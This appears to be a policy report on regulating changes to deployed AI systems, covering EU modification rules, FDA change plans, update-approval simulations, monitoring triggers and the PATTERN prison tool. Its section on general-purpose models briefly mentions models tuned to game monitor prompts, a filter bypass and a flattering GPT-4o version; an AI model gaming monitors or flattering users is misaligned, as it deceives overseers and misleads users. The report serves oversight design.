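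In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the guidelines include criteria, a list of the layers at which systems change, and examples of changes that do and do not qualify. It cites the method in draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as a model. That draft treats a software update as substantial, rather than routine, if it creates new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate.

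Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among CERRE's members and gave support or input to the series that includes this paper, although the views are the author's own. Companies that often update their software would save money if regulators read the definition narrowly, and CERRE recommends that it generally exclude routine changes. The cases do not depend on that recommendation.

### Four linked hospital systems

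In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors for surgical patients. Before an operation, System A estimates the patient's risk of death or major complications. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and alerts staff earlier about those A rated as high risk. System D uses C's output to help staff allocate beds and decide on discharges. Each system has passed its own conformity assessment.

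The vendor of system A then recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor's advance plan covers this update, so by itself it is probably not a substantial modification. But the same score now has a different meaning, and systems B and C may be receiving inputs outside the range their vendors tested.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version of system A overestimated the risk for elderly patients, and the update moves 200 of them from the high-risk class to the low-risk class. System C now requires worse readings before it issues an alert for these patients. Ten of them deteriorate on the ward. C would have caught nine at its earlier alert level but catches only six at the new one, so three more patients deteriorate without an alert because system A became more accurate.

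Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 might help with such cases. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, when several systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, the draft treats them as a single system to decide whether it is high-risk. If regulators used the same approach for modifications, the update to A would be a change to one large system. However, nobody has assessed the four systems together, so there would be no original assessment to compare the change with. It is also unclear who would be responsible for carrying out a joint assessment.

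Without waiting for an answer, the hospital could run old cases through A and C together and count the missed deteriorations before it installs the update. It would need test copies of both systems, which its contracts may not provide.

### The FDA's advance plans

A predetermined change control plan is a list of future changes, with the tests they must pass, that a regulator approves in advance. Without one, manufacturers of AI medical devices in the United States might have to apply to the FDA separately for each change. The FDA introduced the idea in its 2019 discussion paper, and the 2022 appropriations bill gave it a basis in statute, as an FDA presentation explains. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes what a plan for an AI device should contain. This is guidance, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies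 the law.

The FDA recommends that a plan have three parts:

- The description of modifications sets out the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them. As National Law Review summarises it, this part covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures for each change.
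- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes, and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Suppose the vendor of the deterioration score sells it as a medical device and writes such a plan. The description lists two changes: yearly retraining on the same inputs and an adjustment for a new type of laboratory analyser. It does not include new inputs or use with children.

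For the yearly retraining, the protocol requires data from at least four hospitals, including 40,000 admissions that the vendor keeps apart for testing. The new version must have an observed-to-expected ratio between 0.9 and 1.1 in every age group, and its AUROC must be no more than 0.01 below the original version's. The vendor will install it at one hospital first and keep the old version ready for a month. According to the impact assessment, retraining should keep the estimates accurate but could lengthen the list of patients for the ward team to visit. The assessment also covers the possible effects of a hospital getting a new analyser in the same month as a retrained model.

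A year later the vendor retrains the score. If the new version passes every test, the vendor can release it without another application. If the ratio for patients over 80 is 1.2, the plan does not permit the release, even if the score is better for everyone else. The vendor may also want to add heart-rate data from a wristband. The description does not include that change, so the plan cannot authorise it, however well the new version performs. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

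The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, so an outsider can object to weak tests or a vague list of changes. A provider that carries out its own conformity assessment under the AI Act has no such reviewer at that stage. In both systems, the plan covers only part of what can go wrong. For example, if the hospital halved its ward team, the vendor's yearly tests would not show the effect.

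### Numerical thresholds

A numerical threshold can make it much easier to decide whether a change is substantial. Engineers can calculate whether a change crosses it before a release, and two people who follow the same method should reach the same answer. CERRE suggests that the Commission support its criteria with quantitative thresholds where feasible, as long as these do not favour one technology over another.

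EU banking law has used thresholds for years. Banks may use their own credit risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, and Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sets thresholds for changes to those models. The following example uses an invented rule that requires a bank to get its supervisor's permission for any change that lowers its total capital requirement by at least 10%.

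A bank must hold €600 million of capital against mortgages and €400 million against loans to small businesses. After it changes its model, the figures become €700 million and €300 million. The total is still €1 billion, so the bank does not need permission. But the requirement for small-business loans has fallen by a quarter, and if the new estimates for those loans are wrong, the bank holds too little against them. The supervisor could add a separate threshold for each type of loan, although errors within a type could still cancel out.

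The bank could also make three changes that each lower the requirement by 4%. Together they lower it by about 11.5% (1 − 0.96³). None of the three needs permission unless the rule requires successive changes to be added together.

A capital threshold also measures the danger to the bank and its depositors. If a change left the bank's total capital requirement the same but raised the estimated risk of many self-employed borrowers, they might pay more for loans or lose access to them, and no threshold would cover those effects.

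Companies other than the original developer can train a general-purpose AI model further for their own uses. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, as CERRE describes them, a company that modifies such a model may become its provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. These changes are hard to measure. It is easier to measure computing power, and to treat a modification as significant if it used more than a fixed fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

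The computing power used to modify a model, like the size of an edit, is a poor guide to the ​effect. A developer could use a lot of computing power to train a model on more text similar to its existing training data, and change little. Someone else could weaken the model's safeguards with a short round of training on a few well-chosen examples. A new prompt requires no training, so it would never reach a compute threshold. Such a threshold may still be a workable way to decide which company must write a model's documentation, but a hospital cannot use it to decide whether its application needs new tests.

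### How acceptable updates can add up to a worse device

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied what happens when a manufacturer can keep releasing updates as long as each one passes a test. They were concerned about bio-creep, a problem known from drug trials. If each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the original.

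Their simulated devices detect a medical condition. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the device detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the device clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than a margin ε, and at least one of them improves:

new sensitivity ≥ old sensitivity − ε, and new specificity ≥ old specificity − ε, with at least one of the two higher than before

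The researchers set ε at 5 percentage points. Some tolerance is reasonable, because a device that detects many more cases may be worth a few more false alarms. But suppose a device starts with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, to 77.5% and 81.25%. The next does the reverse, leaving both at 78.75%. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they made the device worse on both measures. After eight updates in this pattern, both measures are 75%.

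A manufacturer can only estimate these measures from a sample of patients, so a bad update sometimes passes by chance. If each of 20 bad updates independently had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Such an error is more likely with software than in drug development because a software manufacturer can propose a new version every month.

The researchers compared six policies for approving updates:

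- *Blind* approves everything.
- *Fixed* approves nothing after the original version.
- *Reset* tests each update against the latest approved version, at the usual 5% significance level.
- *Baseline* tests each update against the original version, at the same level.
- *BAC*, short for "bad approval count", requires an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps.
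- *BABR*, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", makes the same comparisons, but allows more approvals once the manufacturer has shown real improvements.

Under BAC, each new round of tests uses up part of the permitted 0.2, and that part becomes available again once the round drops out of the window. Spread evenly over 15 rounds, the 0.2 allows an error rate of about 1.3% per round, so the manufacturer needs stronger evidence than under Reset. If the window never ended, the allowance would run out and the policy would eventually stop approving anything. BABR adds to the allowance whenever a version proves superior to the previous benchmark.

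The table shows sensitivity in three of the simulations. In one, the manufacturer's proposals get slowly worse, as described above. In another, they improve for 15 steps and then alternate between 10 steps of decline and 10 of improvement. In the third, the manufacturer keeps retraining the same kind of model on more data. The researchers ran each simulation 50 times.

| Policy | Slow decline: final version | Alternating: final version | More data: average over the whole run |
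|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Uninformative | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

When the proposed updates slowly got worse, about nine still passed under Reset, and the device lost around 7 points of both sensitivity and specificity. Baseline prevented most of this loss because it always compared a new version with the original. For the same reason, it did badly in the alternating simulation, where the manufacturer could give up much of the gain once the device had improved well beyond the original. Feng and colleagues call Baseline the worst policy in that simulation, but in their results Blind did slightly worse, and Fixed worse still.

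The strict policies avoided both problems but moderately slowed improvement. With more data, every policy except Fixed ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but BAC and BABR took longer to reach it. In another simulation, where each proposal was 4% better than the version in use, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% with BAC, 77.1% with Reset and 79.0% with Blind.

These results come from simulated devices, mostly with a population that stays the same. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing, BAC sometimes approved an update because it looked better at the time, and the device's average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% if the manufacturer had left it unchanged. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up, confirms that the earlier methods control errors only if the data keep the same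 distribution, and aims to design policies for changing populations. The 2019 study also leaves out devices that recommend treatment, which a regulator would judge by patient outcomes.

Bio-creep can occur under the AI Act if providers judge each change by itself. A provider that checks only whether each update differs much from the previous version is following something like Reset. CERRE suggests that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act's implementation, consider a periodic check on whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. It warns that this would add to providers' work.

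### How much an advance plan should cover

A provider that writes its own plan can make later changes easier by describing them broadly at the start. CERRE calls the scope of the initial assessment a strategic choice because it determines who will have to pay for later reassessments. Feng and colleagues expect companies to list as many future changes as the FDA will allow. If a plan permitted "retraining to improve performance" and let the vendor choose the measure and the test data, it would allow almost any change. The vendor could then release a version that had a better average score but missed more deteriorations among the oldest patients.

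Manufacturers can also change a product for reasons that have little to do with patients. Feng and colleagues mention drug and device makers that have used modifications to extend patents, sell a supposedly new product or make it harder for competitors to compare their products with the modified one. A broad plan would let a software company do the same more quickly.

A narrow plan may also lead a provider to leave a known fault in place if the repair requires a new assessment. In the simulations, refusing all updates was the safest policy when the proposals were getting worse, but the worst policy whenever real improvements were available. A new assessment may be less of a burden than it seems, since the EU's general guide to product rules does not require a provider to repeat tests on aspects that the modification has not affected. Some repairs also deserve a full assessment because they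 change a system's purpose, as happened when the maker of the health score changed its target from cost to a mix of cost and health.

Whether a change should require a new assessment depends heavily on how long a faulty update would stay in use. Suppose a fault in the deterioration score causes 10 missed deteriorations a month, and a new assessment of the repair would take four months. Waiting for the assessment would lead to 40 missed deteriorations. If an advance plan covers the repair, the vendor can release it at once, but suppose one repair in ten is itself faulty and causes 30 missed deteriorations a month until somebody notices. The expected number of missed deteriorations is then 0.1 × 30 × 3 = 9 if noticing takes three months, and 72 if it takes two years. The two approaches lead to the same expected number if noticing takes about 13 months, assuming the new assessment would have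 caught every faulty repair. A hospital that checks outcomes every month can therefore accept a broader plan than one that rarely checks them.

A regulator can decide which changes to permit separately from how strictly to test them. It could allow many kinds of retraining and still choose the test data, set the limits for each group of patients, and require a comparison with every version it has approved. The provider could then improve its system without choosing the standard it must meet. This would work less well for a new prompt or a new underlying model, because nobody can list in advance all the ways the system's behaviour might change.

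Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing the device's average performance. They therefore suggest that experts could carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. For the deterioration score, the vendor would have to keep a working copy of every approved version. The experts could then run all of them on the same recent patients to see whether the current version is better than the one the hospital originally bought.

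## Triggers: what should start a review

Rules on modifications apply only when someone changes a system, so institutions also need other triggers for review. A trigger is a condition set in advance that, when met, requires someone to review the system.

A trigger needs a signal that somebody watches, a threshold, a named person who must act, and a deadline. The hypothetical hospital might adopt this one: "If a month's deteriorations differ from the predicted number by more than 42, the head of patient safety must open a review within five working days."

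If the rule had no threshold, managers would have to decide whether a number was worrying after seeing it, when they might have reasons to hope it was not. If the rule named nobody, each person at the monthly meeting could assume someone else was dealing with the problem. Without a deadline, the review might start after the fault had done most of its harm.

A trigger obliges the institution to review the system, which may turn out to need no correction. Some automated set-ups skip the review and retrain the model whenever an alarm goes off. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a policy that could also alert a person or return to an earlier version. On one stream of data, this policy retrained the model 60 times in 30 runs before the researchers introduced any change, while a binary policy did so 510 times. Some of that early retraining may have been justified, because the data already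 contained some real drift.

### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | A full review every January | Slow faults and old mistakes that nobody suspects | Harm that starts and ends between reviews |
| Change to a component | The vendor installs a new data feed | Deliberate changes, before any outcomes come in | Drift, and changes that nobody announces |
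| Statistical alarm | 260 deteriorations against 200 predicted | Faults that move a number somebody tracks | Rare faults, and errors in the reference standard itself |
| Incident | A patient scored at 1% dies before anyone visits | Severe failures, even a single one | Small harms spread over many people |
| Accumulated complaints or overrides | Five complaints about refusals in a month | Faults in the human steps, or of a kind that no test covers | Harm to people who do not know of it or do not complain |
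| Loss of evidence | The study behind the approval turns out to contain errors | Approvals that no longer have a sound basis | Faults in a system whose evidence still looks good |

A calendar trigger starts a review even if nobody has noticed anything wrong, but it is slow. If a fault is equally likely to start at any point in the year, it will run for six months on average before a yearly review begins.

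An incident is weak evidence about whether a score is accurate. Of the 9,000 patients the hospital's score puts at 1% risk, about 90 will deteriorate even if every estimate is right. The threshold for an incident trigger is therefore the severity of the event. If a patient scored at 1% dies, that justifies checking the patient's data, which might show that the laboratory results never arrived. Incident triggers also depend on someone noticing the event. Rao and colleagues quote workshop participants who thought that incident monitoring relied too much on what reached the news, and they cite a paper on the question of how to record a harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single case shows it.

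Complaints can reveal faults that tests of the model cannot. When the reviewer's caseload at the first benefits agency tripled, wrongful refusals rose from about 20 a month to 180. If one in 20 wrongly refused applicants complains, complaints would rise from about one a month to nine. They would reach a threshold of five a month by chance in only about one normal month in 270, but in 19 out of 20 months with the heavier caseload.

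This works only if people remain about as likely to complain about a bad decision. An agency that made its complaints form harder to find would get fewer complaints without making better decisions. Rao and colleagues report a worry that people will ignore automatic requests for feedback, or that only the unhappy will answer them. Complaints from an unrepresentative group can still be useful if the agency compares their number with its own past numbers and does not treat it as an error rate.

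A review should start when the number of overrides, cases where staff reject the system's output, rises above one threshold or falls below another. The overloaded reviewer rejected a smaller share of drafts because she had stopped reading most of them, so an agency that looked only for increases would have missed the problem.

### How often a healthy system sets off an alarm

Even if the hospital's score is exactly right, the number of deteriorations will vary from month to month. For independent and fairly rare events, the standard deviation, a measure of this variation, is roughly the square root of the expected number. With 200 expected deteriorations it is about 14. A count of 260 is more than four standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance in fewer than one month in 10,000. (In an influenza outbreak the events are not independent, so counts vary more than this.)

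A smaller difference is harder to interpret. One common rule raises an alarm when a count is more than two standard deviations from the prediction in either direction, which here means a difference of more than 28. An accurate score will break this rule by chance in about 4.55% of months. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then

1 − 0.9545¹² ≈ 43%

If the hospital applies the rule separately to ten wards whose counts are independent, it makes 120 comparisons a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9545¹²⁰, or more than 99%. That chance would be lower for groups that overlap, such as women and patients over 80, because their alarms would tend to coincide.

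A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real faults harder to detect. The table gives approximate figures for thresholds of two and three standard deviations, assuming 20 expected deteriorations per ward each month and a fault that raises the true number by 30%.

| | Two standard deviations | Three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false alarm a year, hospital total | 43% | 3% |
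| At least one false alarm a year, ten wards | Over 99% | 28% |
| Chance of detecting the fault in a given month, hospital total | 97% | 86% |
| Chance of detecting the fault in a given month, if it affects one ward | 30% | 7% |

The stricter threshold suits the hospital total but would usually miss a fault in a single ward. The hospital could use both thresholds. A difference of two standard deviations might require an analyst to spend an hour checking the data feed, and a difference of three might require the head of patient safety to open a full review. False alarms are much easier to tolerate when they take an hour to check than when they occupy a committee.

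The analyst can also add up the deteriorations over several months. In six months, the affected ward would have about 156, against 120 expected. The standard deviation of the total is about 11, so the excess is more than three standard deviations, although few of the individual months would have stood out. But waiting six months to check the total lets the fault run that long, and checking it every month adds another chance of a false alarm each time.

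### Sequential tests

An ordinary statistical test controls the false-alarm rate for one look at the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeating such a test as the data come in. The test kept to its nominal false-alarm rate of 10% when run once, but quickly exceeded it when repeated. *Who Drifted* (2026) found a similar problem in the evaluation of language models. The test it describes as the industry standard, which compares recent results with a baseline after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for continuous checking did so on 3%.

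Tests of the second type are called sequential, and one way to understand them is as a bet. The hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets every month that deteriorations are running 10% above the prediction. If the count is x, it multiplies the stake by

1.1ˣ / e²⁰

A count of 220 multiplies the stake by about 2.6, and a count of 200 by about 0.39. If the score is right, or predicts too many deteriorations, the stake does not grow on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the stake *ever* reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often the hospital looks. The hospital can therefore raise the alarm at 20 and keep its false-alarm rate at 5% or less for as long as the test runs. (The formula assumes that the counts vary in the way described above, so an outbreak would weaken the guarantee.)

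If the count is 220 every month, the stake passes 20 in the fourth month. A single count of 260 multiplies the stake by 119, so the alarm goes off at once. Larger faults generally take less time to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of its method is shorter when the average error has grown more.

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply the same kind of reasoning to almost any model. The institution chooses a measure of error that cannot exceed some maximum, such as the share of wrong answers, and a tolerance for how much worse the model may get. The method then has three steps:

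1. Calculate an upper limit for the model's original error, using a sample of test cases with known answers.
2. Calculate a lower limit for its current error, and update this limit as new answers arrive. The limit has to be valid at all times at once, which is what makes continuous checking safe.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit for the current error exceeds the upper limit for the original error by more than the tolerance.

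In one of their simulations, the tolerance was 5 percentage points, and testing on 1,000 cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points in the original error. With these figures, a model with a 10% error in its original test would set off the alarm only when the data showed that its current error was above 17.5%. A larger original test would bring that threshold closer to 15%.

The tolerance keeps harmless changes from setting off an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then fed it distorted images. Shifting the digits was arguably the mildest distortion to the human eye, but it was the only one that consistently did serious harm to the network's accuracy. With photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. An alarm for any change in the images would also have gone off in the harmless cases, and someone judging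 by eye might have ignored the shifted digits.

A lender can also choose a signal that ignores a change it already knows about. More borrowers default during a recession, so a model may predict too few defaults but still be right about which borrowers are riskier. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the calibration slope and is designed not to react to the overall number of defaults. The lender would need a separate trigger for that number, since it can lose money even when the model ranks loans accurately.

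A test that has been running for a long time can be slow to react. After a year of exactly 200 deteriorations a month, the hospital's stake would be about 0.00001. If the count then rose to 220 a month, the bet would need 15 months to reach 20, compared with four months for a new bet. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any of them reaches the threshold. This changes the guarantee, because with endless new tests a false alarm will eventually occur. The hospital can instead control the average time until one does. If it starts a new bet each month and raises an alarm at 100 instead of 20, that average is at least 100 months. In this example, the higher threshold delays detection of a steady count of 220 by only one month, from four months to five.

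### When outcomes arrive late

All these calculations need outcomes. The hospital learns within days whether a patient deteriorated, but *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives typical delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. The false-alarm guarantee of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method still holds when outcomes arrive late and in batches, but the method cannot detect a fault before its outcomes arrive. If a lender waits 24 months for outcomes and then needs four months of them to be confident, a faulty model will have been making decisions for 28 months when the alarm goes off.

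*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested this with a simulated classifier for mental-health data. An alarm was set to go off if precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell by more than 5%. It went off soon after the decline began when outcomes were available immediately, but did not go off before the simulation ended when outcomes took months to years, a realistic delay in mental health.

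Institutions can meanwhile monitor the inputs and scores, which are available immediately. The simulation also tested this by checking 22 inputs at every step for a shift in distribution. The checks raised occasional alarms from the start, and these were unrelated to how much the data had changed. The number of comparisons is again part of the problem. If each input had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one among 22 independent inputs would be about 20% at every step.

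Solozobov tested four such monitors on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. He altered the data in three ways: by changing the inputs, by changing the relation between inputs and outcomes, and by changing both. The monitors responded when the inputs changed. When only the relation changed, their readings were identical to those on the unaltered data, because the monitors use only the inputs and the model's outputs, which stayed the same. The combined alarm also reached its maximum in later years even on unaltered data, because the loans had changed naturally since the reference period. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, but the monitors' inability to detect a change in the relation alone follows from their design and does not depend on his dataset.

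If late laboratory results explain the hospital's 260 deteriorations, a monitor that counts missing inputs can raise an alarm the day the delays begin. If the explanation is a new strain of influenza that makes the same vital signs more dangerous, the inputs may look normal and the problem may appear only in the outcomes. An input monitor is therefore a useful early trigger, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a system is working.

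An institution can also pay to learn some outcomes sooner. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) reviews several methods for this, including one that combines signals from the inputs with expert judgements requested on selected cases. The benefits agency could have an investigator check 50 randomly chosen applications a week, and more in weeks when the inputs look unusual. The agency would then have to adjust its statistics for the extra cases, because they are not a random sample of all applications.

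The evidence is mixed on whether getting outcomes sooner helps. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, removing the delay in outcomes improved results on one group of data streams and made them clearly worse on another. Whether faster outcomes help apparently depends on the data and on how the institution responds to those outcomes.

### Triggers for general-purpose AI models

A company that provides a general-purpose model often has no single outcome to count, because the model may write code for one customer and summarise legal documents for another. Abraham and Bucknall, whose scorecard showed how little outsiders can verify about such models, propose triggers based on behaviour and triggers based on changes to components, with each type creating a different duty.

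| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation under the EU AI Act, and possibly reconsider who counts as the model's provider |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of fixed prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
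| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the available tools | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The proposal requires more of a company when there is stronger evidence that something important has changed. A company that edits a prompt every day would have to keep a public log but could usually avoid a full evaluation. Users who noticed worse answers could check the log for a change on the same date. Anthropic's users had no such log in April 2026, when two short sentences in a prompt made Claude Code worse.

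The drift trigger seems too lenient for some faults. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o had no new dangerous capability, and flattery is not a change in refusals. Unless the benchmarks included a test for flattery, the update would probably have set off only the drift trigger, which would have required OpenAI to revise a document. An institution that adopted the scheme could fix this by adding a higher drift threshold that requires an evaluation.

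Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. They leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much, which are partly questions of value. They acknowledge that companies could game any threshold by tuning their models to the monitor's prompts. Replacing the prompts regularly or letting approved outsiders use secret ones would make this harder, but they do not expect these measures to solve the problem. They also propose legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, since many companies' terms of service discourage such tests. The scheme works best for models that a company runs on its own servers, because nobody can log every change once people can download the weights.

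The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance with the AI Act, uses loss of evidence as a trigger. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a report on each of their most advanced models, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to believe that this justification has been undermined.

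This can cover cases that the three triggers above would miss. Suppose a report argues that a model is safe to release because a filter blocks requests for help with weapons, and a researcher then publishes a simple way around the filter. The report's argument no longer holds, but a component log and a drift monitor would not show a problem, because the company has not changed any component and the model gives the same answers to the same prompts as before.

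The weakness of such a trigger is its threshold. Abraham and Bucknall, who discuss the Code among other current frameworks, complain that these frameworks often use words such as "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining when a company must disclose a change or repeat an evaluation. The company also has an interest in concluding that its own justification still stands. It could reduce this problem by listing the facts each safety claim depends on when it writes the report. If the list included "no known method gets past the filter in more than 1% of attempts", outsiders could tell when the company had to act.

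### A yearly review required by law

The US federal prison system provides a well-documented example of a calendar trigger. Its risk tool, PATTERN, uses factors such as age, criminal history and conduct in prison to estimate a person's risk of reoffending within three years of release. It has separate scales for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending. Each person's score places them at minimum, low, medium or high risk. Only people in the two lower categories are eligible for time credits that can move them to community supervision earlier.

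The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Attorney General to review, validate and publish the system every year. The review must include a statistical validation of the tool and a search for "unwarranted disparities" in reoffending between groups of similarly classified prisoners. The law does not specify how large a disparity must be to count as unwarranted.

The prison service began using version 1.2 in January 2020. That August, the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired two outside consultants for the first review. The institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that the consultants found three errors in the published points and one in the boundary between risk levels. For example, on the scale for violent reoffending by men, the item for time since the last serious infraction gave 0, 2, 4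 or 6 points when it should have given 0, 1, 2 or 3.

The consultants also found mistakes in the data used to build the tool. The developers had fitted it using people's age at release, but prison staff score people on their age at assessment. The developers had also counted each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed work programme. When the consultants corrected the data and refitted the model, 37 of the 60 possible weights changed.

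They then compared the old version with the provisional new one for everyone in federal prison on 28 November 2020. About 4.2% of men (5,130) crossed the line that determines eligibility for time credits. Of these, 2,337 had a higher risk rating under the new version than under the old, and 2,793 had a lower one. Among women, 4.5% crossed the line.

A statistical alarm would have been a poor way to find these mistakes, because someone scored and released in January 2020 would not complete the three-year follow-up until January 2023. The tool's ranking accuracy also looked good, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79 for version 1.2. The consultants found the errors within a year because a law required a review of the data and code whether or not anything seemed wrong.

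The correction took longer. The January 2021 report postponed the statistical revalidation until after the repairs. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (December 2021), the prison service fixed the scoring errors in version 1.2-R and reassessed 1,745 people whose risk level the errors had affected. It left the weights unchanged until version 1.3 was ready. That version's new boundaries between risk levels date from 7 May 2022, 16 months after the first report, according to score sheets collected by NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers. Prisoners were affected less than they might have been, because the pandemic had disrupted the programmes through which they earn credits.

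The second review also found a problem with the steps staff did by hand, which a test of the formula alone would have missed. When researchers calculated the risk levels by computer, more than 20% of people in custody had a different level from the one staff had recorded.

It also found that PATTERN predicted reoffending less accurately for some racial groups than for others. Of 48 tests for such differences, 28 were statistically significant. On the general scale, the tool overpredicted reoffending by Black women by 6% to 7% relative to white women, and underpredicted it for Native Americans by 12% to 15%. For Black men, the difference was not significant among those released in 2014 and 2015, but the tool overpredicted reoffending by 2% for those released in 2016 and by 3% for those released in 2017. The reviewers thought this might be a trend.

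In 2022 the Department of Justice consulted experts and the public on how to reduce these disparities, including by changing the definition of reoffending. Its fourth review, *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), came out in August 2024. The department found that the tool was still accurate overall but still overpredicted general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. The trigger worked in that the department kept reviewing the tool and publishing its findings, but a duty to review every year does not determine which results require a correction, or by when.

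### Who should monitor, what and how often

A law says who must review PATTERN and when. But Rao and colleagues found in a March 2026 study for NIST that these matters are unsettled for most AI systems. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with government staff, companies and researchers. The study collects questions and opinions, so it cannot show how many institutions have working triggers, but the questions cover every part of a trigger.

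Participants were unsure who should monitor a system and who should fix any problems. They asked whether the scope of monitoring should depend on risk or on the particular use, and at what point an AI feature in an ordinary commercial product is too minor to monitor. They wanted thresholds for deviation from a baseline, but also asked whether anyone had established baselines. One participant asked about frequency: "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether events or dates should determine the schedule. Some said it was unclear what to do after a monitor detected an anomaly. A paper cited in the study raises the question of when an institution can stop re-evaluating a model, for instance after withdrawing it.

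How often to check depends on the signal, and one system may need several schedules. The hospital expects about 47 deteriorations a week, with a standard deviation of nearly 7. A 30% excess would be 14 extra cases, only about two standard deviations, so an ordinary weekly check would either miss many such faults or raise many false alarms. A monthly check of outcomes suits this hospital better, unless it uses a sequential test. But it can count missing laboratory results every day, because a sudden gap is obvious.

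No single party sees every change, so a contract can assign each responsibility to whoever has the relevant information. The hospital's contract could require a named person at the vendor to report every component change before it takes effect, and a named person at the hospital to respond to alarms based on outcomes. If a third company runs the underlying model, the vendor would need a similar promise from that company. Otherwise, the vendor's reports would omit changes it did not know about.

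## Judgement: who decides that the system is wrong, and by what standard

An alarm gives an institution a reason to examine a system before anyone reaches a verdict, which is a decision, by someone with the right to make it, that the system fails a stated standard. Suppose the hypothetical hospital's score has a fault in one month out of 50, and the fault raises deteriorations 30% above the prediction. An alarm set at two standard deviations detects 97% of faulty months and goes off by chance in 4.55% of healthy ones. Over 1,000 months, the 20 faulty months produce about 19 genuine alarms and the 980 healthy ones about 45 false alarms, so fewer than a third of the alarms are genuine. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would give about 17 genuine alarms and 3 false ones.

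Even a genuine alarm doesn't identify the fault, so the hospital has to find the cause before it can choose a repair, as with the ratio of 1.3.

### Letting the alarm correct the system

An institution could let each alarm trigger an automatic correction, without anyone first deciding whether the system is wrong. A faulty system stays in use while a committee deliberates, and committee members get tired, disagree and sometimes have reasons to defend the system. Human review seems to add only delay if the institution can measure the system against the standard, has set a threshold that reflects the consequences of error, and has a safe correction ready.

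The hospital can measure its ratio of observed to expected deteriorations. The benefits agency can count how many applications its model flags, but it cannot determine by counting whether a missing tenancy agreement should make an applicant look suspicious. Automatic correction can only adjust a system toward a standard that someone has expressed as a number. If that number is the share of flags that lead to a refusal, the system may raise it by flagging people who have trouble producing documents.

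The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that refitting a healthy score leads to 4 missed deteriorations, and that leaving a faulty score in use during a review leads to 6. For simplicity, assume that refitting repairs every real fault and that reviewers make no mistakes. At two standard deviations, about 70% of alarms are false. Automatic refitting then leads to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 missed deteriorations per alarm on average, and review leads to 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so review is better. At three standard deviations, the figures are about 0.5 for automatic refitting and 5.2 for review, so automatic refitting is much better.

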